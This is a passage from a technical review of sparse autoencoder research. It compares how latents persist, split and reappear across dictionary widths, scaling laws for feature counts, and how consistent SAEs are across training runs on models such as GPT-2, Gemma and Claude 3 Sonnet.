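The wider SAE had 879 reconstruction latents, but the narrow SAE had only 768 latents in total, so many reconstruction latents must share a counterpart. Some of these are ordinary cases of splitting. Others resemble several narrow latents, which suggests that the wider SAE combined features that the narrow one represented separately. Retraining alone doesn't explain the novel latents, because Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents when they compared SAEs of the same width.

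New latents also kept appearing at larger widths. Bussmann and Leask went through their SAEs from narrowest to widest and collected every latent whose similarity to all those already collected was below 0.7. They collected 40,214 of the 97,536 latents in seven SAEs, and their intermediate totals suggest that the share stayed near 40% throughout. The combined dictionary reconstructed activations better than the SAE with 98,304 latents, but it had many more latents active at once.

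### Breaking latents into parts

Novel latents show that narrow SAEs are incomplete. To test whether the latents of a wide SAE are irreducible, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of a GPT-2 SAE's 49,152 latents instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German words, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

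In a test of these decompositions, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, received descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy, though, because the four wrong options described random latents, so knowing the general topic would often be enough.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. By comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture about 5% of an unrelated direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The latents share a lot of structure, but the unexplained 45% of the variance might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

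Leask and colleagues also replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE of similar size. After they retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE worked almost as well as before, so they concluded that the latents of wide SAEs are composed of latents from narrow ones.

This is good evidence that many latents in this SAE are reducible, but it does not show which directions are basic in GPT-2. Peng and colleagues decomposed latents in the opposite direction, treating those from wide SAEs as parts of those from narrow ones. The Einstein direction could also be an atom that lies near GPT-2's direction for "scientist", since the dictionary model doesn't require atoms to be perpendicular. Even if Einstein is a composite, the cause may be the SAE's L1 penalty, which rewards composites.

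### Matching latents across nine widths

Leask and colleagues measured how many latents in a wider SAE are new, while Peng and colleagues measured how many latents in a narrow SAE still exist in wider ones. For each of two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, Peng and colleagues trained nine TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors, doubling the width each time from 512 to 131,072.

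They then compared each SAE with every wider one. Two latents could be partners if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent could have only one partner per comparison. A latent counted as persistent if it had a partner in every wider SAE.

At width 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents were persistent. These matches cannot be accidents, because two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. To check whether the number of active latents mattered, Peng and colleagues retrained some of the narrower SAEs with $k = 128$ and compared them with the same wider SAEs as before:

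| Model and width | Original $k$ | Persistent at original $k$ | Persistent at $k = 128$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini, 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Gemini, 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| Gemini, 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron, 512 | 32 | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| Nemotron, 4,096 | 32 | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Nemotron, 32,768 | 64 | 38.9% | 41.5% |

The figure of about 70% therefore comes from the most favourable of the three widths in this check, and it depends on $k$. At width 32,768, only 48.5% of latents persist, even though there are only two wider SAEs to match. But widening may not be the main cause of this loss. When Peng and colleagues retrained the Gemini SAE at that width from a different random start, only 54.5% of its latents had a match, so 48.5% is close to the most we could expect. At width 4,096, 87.0% had a match after retraining.

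Persistent latents also tended to be more common, as the recovery principle predicts. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a random persistent latent was active on more texts than a random non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The relationship was weaker at the smallest widths. This pattern is only modest evidence for atoms, because SAEs have more data for learning common latents and might learn them more consistently whichever view is correct.

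Wider SAEs had about as many broad latents as narrower ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. In contrast, when Peng and colleagues clustered the texts with k-means, using more clusters made each cluster smaller. They note that the SAE result is partly forced, because each text must activate a fixed number of latents.

### A parent that disappears and returns

Peng and colleagues also tested whether wide SAEs have latents for both broad and narrow features. They used three hierarchies with known labels: the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species from kingdom to genus. For each category, they used half the data to choose the latent and threshold that detected it best, then measured the F1 score on the other half.

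Average scores were highest at width 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of all three hierarchies. The inputs were short and made for the test, which may have raised the scores. For example, no SAE could reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone, so Peng and colleagues embedded the question "what continent is [city] in".

The letter "a" gives the clearest example of a broad latent that disappears and returns. The table shows how often the best Gemini latent for words starting with "a" fired on words with four different prefixes:

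| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the words that the broad latent missed. At width 131,072, the SAE had both the broad latent and the narrow ones.

However, the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest one. This weakens the evidence for the prediction that lost parents return as width grows, because $k$ also rose from 32 to 128 when they returned in the main experiment.

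Peng and colleagues then searched the widest Gemini SAE for parent-child pairs without using labels, and found 114,762. One chain runs from "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns". They required the parent to fire at least five times as often on texts where the child fires as on texts in general. This excludes any parent that fires on more than a fifth of all texts. A latent that common can easily pass for the parent of many others.

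### What a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows

Both studies relied on a threshold of 0.7, at which a match does not establish that two latents represent the same feature. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length one for a parent and a child, and let a latent combine them in the ratio 1 to $r$:

$$b = \frac{p + rc}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad \langle b, p\rangle = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}} .$$

An equal blend has $r = 1$ and a similarity of 0.707 to the parent, so it passes. It has the same similarity to the child. The table shows how much of the child a latent can contain and still match the parent:

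| Threshold | Largest $r$ | Child's share of the squared length |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 2.29 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 19% |

Peng and colleagues argue that this can make latents look more persistent than they are. In their example, the blended latents "pet + dog" and "pet + cat" would both match latents in a wider SAE that has separate latents for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Persistence would be 100%, even though the two SAEs share no direction. A blend could also match "pet" at one width and "dog" at the next, although those two directions are perpendicular.

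In Leask and colleagues' analysis, the same mistake hides new information. If the narrow SAE has a "pet" latent and the wider SAE has "pet + dog", the blend counts as a reconstruction latent even though the narrow SAE had no direction for "dog". This may explain some of the 281 reconstruction latents that lowered the reconstruction error. The threshold for Gemma is even looser. Bussmann and Leask say they chose 0.7 somewhat arbitrarily, partly because it was near the point where most added latents began to raise the reconstruction error.

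Peng and colleagues also tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.8 would exclude an equal blend. But a lost parent could still pass a higher threshold. At width 2,048, the latent for "a" was 0.92 times the corresponding direction in the widest SAE, plus a small amount of the "ah" direction. It would match even at a threshold of 0.9, although it missed most words that start with "ab", "ap" or "as".

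### Matching latents by when they fire

We can catch that failure by comparing when latents are active. Peng and colleagues repeated the persistence test using the correlation between latents' activities, with the same threshold of 0.7. At width 4,096, 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents were persistent by this measure.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that the two measures can disagree completely. Two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. In practice the measures often agree. Leask and colleagues found that one measure explained 87% of the variance in the other for pairs of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in their two narrowest SAEs.

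In the letter "a" example, comparing activity gives the right answer. The latent at width 2,048 fired on about 37% of the test words with the four prefixes, while its counterpart in the widest SAE fired on about 96%. If both were equally strong whenever they fired, their similarity on these words would be about 0.6, which is below the threshold.

But comparing activity has a blind spot of its own. Suppose that a parent latent splits into several latents, each of which takes over some of its inputs without changing its strength. If one of them accounts for a share $s$ of the parent's total squared activity, Suvorikova and colleagues show that its similarity to the parent is

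$$\sqrt{s}.$$

A child with half the total therefore has a similarity of 0.707 and counts as a match for the parent. If the parent splits into three equal parts, each child's similarity is 0.58, which is too low to match. Their measure differs slightly from the correlation that Peng and colleagues used, but the two are nearly equal for latents that rarely fire.

Activity also can't distinguish "pet + dog" from "dog", because both fire on texts about dogs. This matters less for the atomic theory, which guarantees only the firing patterns of hierarchical features, not their directions.

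A threshold of 0.7 would be too low even if the same partner had to pass both tests. If half of all pet texts are about dogs, a latent that blends "pet" and "dog" equally and fires only on the dog texts has a similarity of 0.707 to "pet" on both measures. A threshold of 0.8 would exclude it. Suvorikova and colleagues divide each latent's activity among all its possible counterparts, which gives a set of shares rather than a yes-or-no match. They have applied this method only to SAEs of equal width.

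### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the percentages measure. If every latent of an SAE with 768 latents survived unchanged in one with 1,536, half the latents in the wider SAE would still be new. Leask and colleagues found that 43% were new. The 2,974 persistent Gemini latents from the SAE of width 4,096 equal only 2.3% of the number of latents in the widest SAE. A list of atoms that grows as the SAE widens would produce both results, so the new latents are not evidence against atoms.

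The composites are a more serious disagreement, but the two groups trained their SAEs differently. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs with an L1 penalty and had about 40 active latents, while Peng and colleagues used no such penalty and had up to 128 active latents. If GPT-2 activations contain more than about 40 active features, Leask and colleagues' SAEs would have had to combine some of them.

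But a larger $k$ lowered persistence in five of the six comparisons above. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even larger effect for SAEs of equal width that differ only in their random start. Among latents that ever fired, about 64% had a match at $k = 64$, compared with about 16% at $k = 256$. Neither Leask and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues has established the right $k$ for their models.

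The models also differ. GPT-2's activations at layer 8 of 12 represent one token in its context and must also support later layers' computations, while an embedding summarises a finished text. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 21 separately trained SAEs for each layer of GPT-2 and found that they shared a larger proportion of their latents at deeper layers. Using a model's final output may therefore have helped Peng and colleagues. They also trained each SAE on at least two billion samples, drawn repeatedly from their 90 million vectors, whereas Leask and colleagues used 300 million tokens.

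Both sides can accept that narrow SAEs miss information, that many of their latents have close counterparts in wider SAEs, and that some latents are composites. They can also accept that a broad latent may stop firing on cases it should cover, and that the number of active latents affects this. They disagree about whether SAEs with enough latents, and enough of them active, would split all composites into the same set of atoms.

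### The missing test on residual streams

Peng and colleagues call repeating the persistence test on a language model's residual stream a natural next step, but no one appears to have done it. Leask and colleagues used residual streams, but they mainly report how many latents in the wider SAE are new, not how many latents survive at every greater width.

Other results from wide SAEs on residual streams are less encouraging for the atomic view. *SAEBench* (2025) evaluated Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 to one million latents. Wider SAEs had worse absorption and scored worse on two tests that remove a concept by switching off latents. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measured sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents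 to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after controlling for how often latents fire.

These measures show no sign that broad latents return as SAEs widen to a million latents. But the SAEs in the sensitivity study had only 20 to 200 latents active, and at a given width, those with more active latents had higher sensitivity. The decline could therefore reflect a shortage of active latents, as Peng and colleagues would expect. Their theorems don't give a usable estimate of the width or $k$ at which a lost parent should return, so they could attribute almost any failure to find it to too small a width or $k$.

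## Whether the number of features levels off

Peng and colleagues can attribute a missing parent latent to the SAE being too narrow, but not if the SAE has more latents than there are atoms. Beyond that width, the error and the number of distinct, active latents should both level off, because any extra latents would be inactive or duplicates.

### Dictionaries larger than the truth

Sulam, You and Zhu (2020), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, deliberately trained dictionaries that were too large. They generated 300 artificial training points from 70 atoms in 50 dimensions, using three random atoms for each point, and gave the learned dictionary between 70 and 500 atoms.

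The error on fresh data kept falling past 70 atoms, and dictionaries somewhat larger than that also contained closer matches to the true atoms. The 70 true atoms would have given no error, but training a dictionary of exactly that size did not find them, probably because it settled on a poor solution. Much larger dictionaries overfitted the 300 data points, and their error on fresh data rose again. The size at which the error stops falling can therefore be a poor guide to the size of the true dictionary, even when that dictionary is known and finite.

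Another measure did mark the true size, which was 70 atoms. Sulam and colleagues counted how often the data used the least-used atom in each learned dictionary, and this number dropped sharply as soon as the dictionary had more than 70 atoms. They suggest that such a drop could reveal the size of an unknown dictionary. When they trained 100 atoms on 500 data points, the atoms fell into two clearly separate groups. One group closely matched true atoms and was mostly in frequent use, while the other resembled no true atoms and was rarely used. Keeping only the 70 most-used atoms gave a better dictionary than training 70 from the start.

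This works well partly because all 70 atoms are equally common. Each appears about 13 times in 300 data points, so an atom used only once or twice stands out. Features of text differ far more in frequency. If the $i$-th most common of 4,096 atoms had a frequency proportional to $1/i$, the rarest would be 4,096 times as rare as the most common, and it would be used so little that it would look like a surplus atom. Peng and colleagues' simulations used unequal frequencies, but their widest SAE had exactly as many latents as there were atoms, so they don't show what happens when there are more latents than atoms.

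### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. They called a latent dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens. To prevent dead latents, they started each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction and trained dead latents on the error that the live ones left. Only 7% of latents in their largest SAE were dead, but up to 90% were dead in tests without these measures. A large share of dead latents can therefore result from the training method and does not show that an SAE has run out of features to learn.

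They also fitted a formula to the error of SAEs trained until they stopped improving. For $N$ latents with $k$ active, the fraction of the variance left unexplained is about

$$e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,N^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The left-hand term shrinks as the SAE widens, while the right-hand term does not depend on width. For $k = 32$, the formula gives:

| Latents | Shrinking term | Total error |
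|---:|---:|---:|
| 65,536 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The last row extrapolates far beyond any SAE they trained. Each doubling removes about 11% of the shrinking term, so the curve flattens gradually. Even at unlimited width, the formula leaves 20% of the variance unexplained for $k = 32$ and 18% for $k = 128$. If activations were exact sums of atoms, an ideal SAE with enough active latents would have no error once it had every atom. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may also contain noise or other kinds of structure that SAEs can hardly model. The error could therefore level off while an SAE is still finding new features.

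*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a fit with no floor for much smaller SAEs trained on embeddings of astronomy abstracts. Their error follows $0.61N^{-0.12}$, so it falls by 8% each time $N$ doubles.

Even the 16-million-latent SAE lost a lot of information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. They also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error at a given $k$.

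### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained even wider SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, using an L1 penalty:

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The number of live latents grew more slowly than the width, but this may not mean that the number of features was leveling off. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to revive many of the dead latents, and Gao and colleagues' result supports that expectation. The test for dead latents is also biased against rare features because it used only 10 million tokens. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90% chance of counting as dead.

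A latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two wider SAEs also had latents for earthquakes, but Templeton and colleagues found no counterpart nearby in the smallest SAE.

Many concepts were still missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. To find out what determines whether a concept has its own latent, Templeton and colleagues examined chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They compared each concept's frequency in text with whether the SAEs had a latent for it. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below

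$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}} .$$

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion live latents.

This fits the recovery principle, under which wider SAEs add atoms roughly in order of frequency. It also suggests that the feature count will not level off as long as text contains rarer concepts that the model represents. But the SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's own, so the experiment cannot show whose training text determines the threshold. If the SAEs' text does, the count depends partly on the researcher's choice of data.

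A missing latent does not always mean a missing atom either. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The SAE might likewise have latents that together identify a borough that has no latent of its own.

The main dictionaries of 2025 and 2026 have been narrower. Peng and colleagues stopped at 131,072 latents, and the widest SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released for Gemma 3 have about a million. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire describes fitting 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU and says that memory limits dictionary size. None of these SAEs appears to have reached a plateau.

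Peng and colleagues expect the number of atoms to be very large, so continued growth in the number of features does not count against atoms. Slow growth would not prove that the list is finite, since new features also become rare in an Indian buffet process, which has no limit on the number of features.

### Error that wider SAEs do not remove

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of the activation that SAEs fail to explain, which they call dark matter. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they fit a linear map to predict each error vector, $x - \hat{x}$, from the activation $x$. On held-out activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE.

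Directions missing from the SAE's dictionary could produce this predictable error. If they are roughly perpendicular to the directions the SAE has, projecting the activation onto them recovers the error. A wider SAE could then learn the missing directions.

In the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models, the part of the error that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs widened, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. Widening the SAEs therefore reduced the error almost entirely by shrinking the predictable part. An SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well than one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were harder to interpret.

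The unpredictable part of the error probably contains fewer unlearned features, but the model uses some of the information in it. Both the predictable and unpredictable parts harmed the model's predictions in proportion to their size. Choosing the latents' activities by optimization reduced the unpredictable error only slightly, so a poor encoder was not its main cause. Allowing more active latents also reduced it.

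Dark matter would make a plateau hard to interpret. Even if widening an SAE stopped producing new latents, the unpredictable part of its error might still contain structure that its latents cannot represent. Or that error might be only noise, in which case the SAE could have a latent for every feature and still not fully reconstruct the activations.

### How manifolds can absorb latents

Extra latents may also go to features that an SAE already represents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as the division of $N$ latents among features. Feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and receives $r_i$ latents. If $L_i(r_i)$ is the average loss on the feature when it is active, training minimises

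$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(r_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i r_i = N .$$

The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. This leaves out absorption and composites.

If every feature is either on or off, one latent represents it fully and a second adds nothing. With $N$ latents, the best allocation therefore gives one to each of the $N$ most common features. The number of features found equals the number of latents until every feature has one.

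On a feature manifold, by contrast, more latents can keep lowering the loss by covering smaller patches. Suppose that every feature is a manifold with $L_i(r_i) = r_i^{-\beta}$. One more latent on feature $i$ then lowers the total loss by about

$$\beta\,p_i\,r_i^{-(1+\beta)} .$$

At the best allocation this gain is the same for all features, because otherwise moving a latent from one to another would help. Suppose also that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. It then receives a number of latents proportional to

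$$i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \text{where } \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta} .$$

If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma$ is greater than 1 and these numbers have a finite sum even for an endless list of features. Each common feature keeps a fixed share of the latents, however wide the SAE becomes. The SAE stops finding features roughly where $r_i$ falls to 1, so the number it finds grows as

$$N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

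If $\beta > \alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$.

For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is $1.1/1.5 \approx 0.73$. An SAE with twice as many latents finds 66% more features, and one with ten times as many finds 5.4 times as many features. The most common feature takes about 30% of the latents, and the ten most common take about 65%. An SAE with 100 million latents would find only about 300,000 features.

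A single manifold can have a similar effect. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents in which only the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were discrete, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$. The SAE found 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold. We can check this by setting the gain from one more latent on the manifold equal to the gain from the next discrete feature. If the manifold has $r$ latents and the SAE finds $D$ features, this gives

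$$\beta\,r^{-(1+\beta)} = D^{-(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $D$ is about 3.3 million, close to the simulated result.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because neither exponent is known. They suggest that $\alpha$ may be between 0.5 and 0.7, based on how quickly firing frequency falls with rank in two Gemma Scope SAEs. But in their model the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, and the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74. Taken literally, these give $\alpha$ values of −0.43 and −0.26, which cannot hold for an infinite list of features because the average number of active features would be infinite. Over the range they measured, though, frequencies fall too slowly for common manifolds to take up most of the latents. Splitting and absorption also change how often latents fire, so latent frequencies may differ from feature frequencies.

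The value of $\beta$ depends on the manifold's shape. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial spheres and found that, for some spheres, the loss kept falling until the SAE had at least 10,000 latents. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05. When they let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this case more realistic, since features in language models vary in strength, and say it is probably the strongest argument against manifolds taking up most latents.

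They also looked for signs of tiling in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. If many latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, their directions should be almost parallel. Only 10 to 100 latents in some of the SAEs had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were all dead. This is evidence against fine tiling of circles and other simple curves. It is weaker evidence against tiling of high-dimensional spheres, where thousands of directions can stay well apart.

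### How many features could fit

The size of an activation also limits the number of features. Suppose that a layer stores $m$ features, at most $k$ of them active, with strengths between −1 and 1. Later layers read each feature with a linear probe, which takes the inner product of the activation with a fixed vector, and every reading must be correct to within $\varepsilon$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that for a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of entries $n$ in the activation must be at least of the order of

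$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k},$$

and that order $k^2 \log m$ is enough. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with $n$.

The proof of the second result uses random directions. If each active feature changes the reading of any other by less than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ of them together change it by less than $\varepsilon$. By a standard estimate, about $e^{n\varepsilon^2/(4k^2)}$ random directions can have overlaps this small in a space with a large number of dimensions $n$. For $n = 4{,}096$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that is $6 \times 10^{27}$ directions when $k = 2$ and 9 million when $k = 4$. When $k = 8$, the estimate is only 55, far fewer than the 4,096 perpendicular directions that fit in the space.

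These figures apply when a network must represent features accurately even in the combination that produces the most interference. In most combinations the interference partly cancels, so a network that tolerates occasional errors could store many more features. Nonlinear methods of reading features also raise the limit.

An exponential ceiling limits how many features could fit but doesn't determine how many the network has learned, so it can't settle whether the number of features levels off. A ceiling of $10^{27}$ is compatible with a thousand features or a trillion. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of features, so it cannot show that such a list exists.

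A network may have many latents with similar directions and still have room for more features. Garg and colleagues show that the directions of different features can overlap strongly, as long as each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. For example, "cat" and "happy" could have similar directions, and two suitable probes could still read both perfectly.

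### What 12 million live latents could mean

The widest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 11.7 million live latents. The allocation model shows how many features this number could represent if $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$:

| Assumption | Features found |
|---|---:|
| Every feature is discrete | 11.7 million |
| Only the most common feature is a manifold | about 680,000 |
| Every feature is a manifold | about 60,000 |

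The exponents for Claude are unknown, so these are illustrations rather than estimates. Counting latents can also overstate the number of features, because some latents may represent combinations of features. Nine latents for coloured shapes could represent only six features, and the eleven latents for San Francisco could be eleven features or combinations of a few. The count can be too low as well, because it omits features too rare for the SAE to learn and any structure in the unexplained error.

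The number of latents is therefore an unreliable measure of the number of features. The number of live latents could keep growing even if the network has a finite list of features, because some of those features are manifolds or because the SAE keeps forming composites. It could also level off before the SAE has found every feature, because of dead latents or too little training data.

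## Whether separate training runs, datasets and models agree

Researchers can partly check whether an SAE's latents are the right ones by training a second SAE from different random weights (a different seed). If a single dictionary produced the activations and training can find it, both SAEs should return it.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions under which two runs must agree. Their theorem compares an SAE trained on a full dataset with one trained on a random part of it. As the dataset grows, the directions of the two SAEs become the same, apart from their order, if:

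- both runs minimise the same loss;
- the average loss on each dataset approaches the loss on unlimited data;
- training gets close to the lowest possible loss;
- all dictionaries with the lowest loss on unlimited data have the same directions.

If two runs disagree despite plenty of data, training may have settled on a poor solution, or several dictionaries may be equally good. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the SAE loss. Agreement is also ambiguous, because the conditions concern the loss and not the network's own features. If a dictionary of composites such as "blue square" has the lowest loss, every run could find the same composites.

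### How to match two dictionaries

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so researchers have to pair up the latents of two runs before comparing them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose apply it once to the encoder directions and once to the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both similarities are at least 0.7.

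The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) instead reports the average absolute similarity between paired decoder directions. This average can be much higher than the fraction of latents that are shared. When Ghosh and colleagues compared an SAE trained on 5 million activations from Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million, the average decoder similarity was 0.45, but only 2.2% of latents were shared.

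### What each view predicts

None of the four views predicts a specific percentage of agreement. If atoms exist, well-trained SAEs with a suitable number of active latents should agree on the common atoms, whatever the seed or text. They may disagree about rare atoms, and if an SAE has more latents than there are atoms, the extra latents need not match. Expecting different language models to agree requires the further assumption that they share their atoms, as Peng and colleagues suggest.

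If features depend on resolution, SAEs trained from different seeds could still agree closely, since one dictionary could be clearly the best at a given width. High agreement between SAEs trained on different texts would be harder to explain, because different texts should favour different groupings. The neuron view implies nothing about SAEs, because a model's neurons stay the same however often researchers retrain an SAE on it.

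If features are manifolds, separate runs should find the same subspaces but may cover them with different latents. The usual matching threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.7, can hide this difference. Suppose $N$ latents are evenly spaced around a circle, and a second run learns the same arrangement rotated by a random angle. Every latent then has a partner in the other run within $180/N$ degrees. With four latents, the similarity is at least $\cos 45° = 0.707$, so all four match. With eight, it is at least 0.92. So agreement at this threshold can't distinguish eight atoms from eight arbitrary patches of a circle. Latents that cover higher-dimensional manifolds can look less stable, because they can be further apart.

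### When the true dictionary is known

Experiments on artificial data show that runs can miss atoms that exist. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct width and number of active latents. When all atoms were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three atoms, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

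When the atoms' frequencies varied widely, as they probably do in text, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the atoms. Three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the ones that occurred most often. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well without finding the atoms. This is a demanding test, though, because 20 active atoms is a lot for 100 dimensions.

Runs can also disagree even when they recover the atoms. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data from 80 atoms. The average similarity between atoms and their matching latents was 0.95, but between runs it was only 0.77. The spare latents had learned other versions of the same atoms, and these versions differed from run to run. With 80 latents for 800 atoms, the two averages were 0.75 and 0.60. Low agreement could therefore mean that an SAE is too wide or too narrow.

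### Different seeds, same text

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Two SAEs trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. In further tests on Pythia, overlap fell with greater width or more active latents, and rose with longer training.

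They then compared nine SAEs for Pythia and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If every latent had a 42% chance of matching in each of the other eight runs, only about 1% would have no match. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reliably they reappear. Some latents without a match are still easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

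Song and colleagues found much higher consistency in the same model, with an average similarity of about 0.80 between TopK SAEs. Several choices help to explain the gap:

- **Measure.** An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents are shared. About 83% of their pairs had a decoder similarity above 0.58, which is an easier test than 0.7 for both encoder and decoder.
- **Width.** Their SAEs had 16,384 latents, half as many as Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for the same model and an eighth as many as those for Llama.
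- **Settings.** They tried several settings for each design and reported the one with the highest consistency.
- **Location.** They used the residual stream instead of an MLP block's output.

The TopK design that Song and colleagues emphasise can't explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose's figures of 42% and 30% also come from TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than those with an L1 penalty, which had more rarely active latents, but Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent.

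*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* supports Paulo and Belrose on this point. It compared 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, and also tested other designs. For each latent, it measured how often another run had a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
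|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

The L1 SAEs agree most but reconstruct activations less well. Their agreement is also weak evidence for atoms, because an L1 penalty favors the same composites in every run.

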